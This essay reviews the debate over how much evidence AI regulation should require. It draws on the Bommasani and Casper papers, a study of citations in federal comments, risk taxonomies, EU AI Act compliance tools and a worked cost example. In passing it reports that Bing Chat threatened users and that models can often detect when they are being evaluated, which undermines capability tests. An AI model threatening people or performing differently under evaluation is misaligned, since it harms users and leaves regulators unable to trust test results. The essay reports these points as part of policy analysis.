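Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* in response to the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. They argued that "highly committal policy" should require evidence of the risks that meets "a high evidentiary standard", because a major law based on a poor understanding of a risk may do more harm than good. They also wanted researchers to study marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

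"A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy" sets four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a taxonomy of policy interventions, and a blueprint that matches responses to conditions, such as a model gaining a specific ability. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still agree in advance on what to do if that ability appears. The two taxonomies are meant to ensure that nobody overlooks an important risk or an attractive solution. None of the milestones explicitly includes testing whether an intervention works, although a good blueprint would depend on such tests.

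Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. He defines rigorous evidence as information from transparent, replicable and sound methods, and scientific consensus as expert agreement that rests on such evidence. He recommends the United Nations climate panel as a model, because its scientists reach conclusions by reasoned agreement instead of voting and record their dissent. By these definitions, agreement among 84 sets of AI principles is not a scientific consensus.

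Requiring strong evidence before acting doesn't have to mean waiting for harm to occur. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at Governor Newsom's request, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great harm.

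### The case that a high bar delays action

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that waiting for it can make it harder to obtain. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but, according to the paper, never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily catch a model insulting a group of people but may miss one that describes the group in subtly worse terms. And a dangerous system can have a good record until it fails. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine launches before it broke apart on the tenth. A strict demand for existing evidence therefore favours action on familiar, measurable harms.

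Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 statement had company roles it didn't list. The 2024 group added a general note about unlisted affiliations that October, and several members publicly listed their roles in 2025. The omission is a reason to read the argument critically, but doesn't show that it is wrong.

Casper and colleagues print a 2024 letter from members of Congress about SB 1047 beside earlier remarks on tobacco and fossil fuels, and invite readers to guess which is which. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain for drastic action. The resemblance shows that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but it can't show that the 2024 letter was one.

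The lessons of the two precedents also differ. By 1965, researchers had been linking smoking to lung cancer for more than a decade, and the US Surgeon General had confirmed the link in 1964. The evidence already met a high standard for action, so the mistake was raising the standard afterward. Climate change is a closer match for AI, because the early warnings were predictions. In 1968, a report for the American Petroleum Institute forecast that carbon dioxide levels could rise 25% by 2000, and energy companies' own models later forecast warming fairly accurately. Bommasani and colleagues use both cases in the California report to argue for disclosure and independent checks.

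The warning was also right in both cases. Estimating how often early action helps would require counting false alarms and measures that backfired, such as the old advice to lay babies on their fronts.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now.

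"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 goals for producing evidence. Governments could set up AI institutes, protect whistleblowers, and require developers to register advanced models, assess risks, commission outside assessments and report incidents. The paper argues that voluntary disclosure won't do the same job, because lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers when an opponent could use the documents in court. In its tally from February 2025, the European Union met nine goals fully and five partly. Britain and the United States each met only one fully, by having a government AI institute.

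Bommasani and colleagues had also recommended transparency requirements, reporting of harmful events after release and possibly a registry of capable models. The California report added protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also support "evidence-seeking policies" in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, though they doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on AI risks. Narayanan had signed the 2024 statement. Both sides would probably accept a law requiring developers to report serious incidents.

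Under the 2024 statement, people who propose a highly committal rule must first show that the risk is real, whereas Casper and colleagues want developers to document risks before anyone has shown that they are serious. The statement doesn't define "highly committal", so the same dispute can arise over any particular rule. It has already arisen over laws that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bommasani and colleagues said that no solid evidence supported the existing thresholds and asked for more rigorous studies. Casper and colleagues reply that computing power and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can test models well, and that a badly placed threshold results in some unnecessary paperwork.

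That reply understates the risk that a process rule may not produce much evidence. New York City's bias-audit law, for example, is a process rule that left outsiders without a list of the employers it covers. Compulsory registration would supply such a list, so registration matters more to Casper and colleagues' programme than its place among 15 goals suggests.

### The evidence that commenters supply

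A burden of proof falls hardest on people who can't get the data. US federal agencies usually invite written comments before they issue a rule, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the evidence in those comments. The study covered 40 AI-related federal proposals and requests for information from 10 agencies, which had drawn 13,698 comments. The team kept 2,664 after removing comments under two pages, duplicates and other unsuitable files. They used a language model to extract the citations, and it found 81% to 90% of those in a sample they had labelled by hand.

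A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. At the same length, comments from universities had 2.4 times as many, those from civil society groups 2.3 times, those from government bodies 2.2 times and those from trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Preprints made up 42% of all citations to research, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter.

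More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 organisations accounted for 55% of these self-citations. The 38 included companies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations. Universities wrote 40% of the research works they cited, and businesses wrote 16% of theirs, although Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. Businesses stand out because 64% of their self-citations were to preprints.

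Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen the choices open to regulators, because the groups cite many types of source. This goes further than the data allow, since a campaign group could cite a court case, a journal article and a website that all support one position. The team coded the type of each source but not its findings, so the study can't show how many citations concerned the effects of a rule. It also doesn't show whether the citations influenced regulators.

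The businesses that build AI systems usually know most about how those systems fail, but their comments cite little evidence. A comment with few citations may still be informative, because a company can describe its own experience without citing anything. An agency can't check an uncited description, though, and universities can't cite records that companies keep private. This supports requiring disclosure instead of relying on evidence that people choose to send.

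### Using a taxonomy without outcome data

An official who has to decide before anyone has measured outcomes can use a taxonomy as a checklist. The best-known evidence that a checklist can save lives comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. In its early use, according to *Evaluation of a countrywide implementation*, compliance with six basic safety steps rose from 33% to 66%, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* found almost 30% lower odds of death after one Chilean hospital adopted the list, but it also notes that checklists did not significantly reduce deaths in Ontario.

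How teams use the list may be part of the explanation. *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery* describes it as a memory aid and a way to get team members talking, and a team that only ticks the boxes gets neither benefit. The surgical list also contains actions that doctors already had reason to trust, such as giving antibiotics within an hour before the first cut. An AI risk taxonomy mostly lists things that might go wrong. It can remind a company that a chatbot might reveal private data, but the company still has to find out which safeguard works.

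A taxonomy can also give people a common vocabulary if they choose the same one. Slattery and colleagues offer theirs as a foundation for defining, auditing and managing AI risks, but *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes several rivals. The auditing organisation Eticas has 10 main risks and 70 detailed categories for tests, while IBM sorts risks by where they arise, such as in training data or in a model's output. IBM also offers software that connects its taxonomy with others, and without such translation, each new vocabulary adds to the confusion.

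A taxonomy's list of interventions may be its most useful part for researchers, because each entry can become a hypothesis. For example, "third-party audit" can become the claim that outside audits reduce wrongful rejections, which a funder can then pay to test.

None of these uses requires a finished taxonomy before a government acts. Casper and colleagues observe that the AI Risk Repository already existed when the 2024 statement made a taxonomy of risks its first milestone. The later classification of 831 mitigations achieves much of the third milestone. The remaining milestones require measurement and judgement, which sorting more documents won't provide.

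### When a taxonomy becomes a form

People who complete a checklist may believe they are safer than they are. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 online tools that tell companies where they stand under the Act. Most turn the Act's risk categories into a questionnaire. Ten covered prohibited practices and ten covered the high-risk classification, but only four or five covered each of the duties that follow, such as managing data, keeping records and arranging human oversight. A user could therefore learn that a system was high-risk without learning much about what to do next.

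Tao and colleagues also ran six imaginary cases through eight questionnaires and got 48 reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may". Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 gave no practical instruction. One chatbot first classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk after the user objected. Tao and colleagues warn of "a false sense of compliance", which is plausible, but they examined the tools, not the beliefs of the people who used them.

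Written procedures can reassure people in the same way. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes an American law firm whose policy required staff to independently verify an AI tool's output. One of its lawyers still filed documents with invented material. The policy didn't specify how much checking the tool needed, which the firm could have learned only by measuring the tool's errors.

A category can also outlast the reason for it. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) explains how IBM's software builds compliance questionnaires around a chosen taxonomy. Once a company must complete such a form before release, staff will look for the risks it lists. But taxonomies reflect their makers' experience. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) acknowledges that its structure is "a residue of practice, not a neutral partition of the risk space", with the most detail in sectors its developers audit often. A company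 in another sector could pass a less detailed set of checks and believe it had been thoroughly assessed.

Changing a category is harder once it is in law. Narayanan and Kapoor question labelling whole fields such as hiring "high-risk", because a program that rejects applicants carries very different risks from one that converts scanned forms into text, though both are used in hiring. Legislators can reduce the problem by defining categories around tasks and setting dates for review. Companies can add an open-ended question about risks that the form leaves out.

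### A cheap measure and a costly one

How much evidence to require depends on the consequences of a mistake. European law contains a version of this idea, the principle of proportionality, which requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its purpose. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply it to tests of whether a model could help hackers. A regulator could begin with a cheap test that points the model to the flawed code. A model that fails even with this help probably couldn't manage a real attack, so the regulator would demand realistic and expensive tests only of models that do well. This works only if the model performs as well as it can during the test, and according to the California report, models can often detect an evaluation.

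The same reasoning applies to choosing rules. Suppose a state uses software to assess disability claims, and officials think there is a 30% chance that it wrongly refuses many people. If it does, the errors do $20 million of harm a year over the software's ten-year life. Otherwise, the harm is negligible.

One response is to log and review a sample of refusals for a year. This costs $0.5 million and catches a tenth of the harm, and the state can stop it at any time. Another is to scrap the software and hire caseworkers, which prevents all the harm but costs $120 million that the state can't recover. A third is to keep the log for a year, learn whether errors are common, and replace the software only if they are.

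| Choice | Gain if errors are common | Gain if errors are rare | Expected gain at a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log for one year | 2 − 0.5 = $1.5 million | −$0.5 million | $0.1 million |
| Replace now | 200 − 120 = $80 million | −$120 million | −$60 million |
| Log, then decide | 2 − 0.5 + 180 − 120 = $61.5 million | −$0.5 million | $18.1 million |

The log alone is worthwhile if the chance is above 25%, whereas immediate replacement is worthwhile only above 60%. Weak evidence therefore justifies the log but not immediate replacement. The log is also far more valuable as a source of evidence than as a safeguard, which is Casper and colleagues' argument for process rules.

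Officials may have little basis for the 30% figure, and counting the guidelines that recommend caseworkers wouldn't give them one. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends asking whether the same action remains justified under each credible possibility. Here, logging first remains the best of the three choices for any chance between about 1% and 87%.

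More severe harm can make immediate replacement the better choice. If common errors did $400 million of harm a year, and the log still caught a tenth of it, immediate replacement would have an expected gain of $1,080 million, against about $1,056 million for logging first. The expected loss from a year's delay would then exceed that from an unnecessary replacement. Advocates of early and late action on AI disagree partly about which of these cases resembles the risks they have in mind.

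The calculation also assumes that the log will show whether errors are common. If staff record refusals but nobody reviews them, the state will know no more at the end of the year than it did at the start, and most of the $18.1 million disappears.
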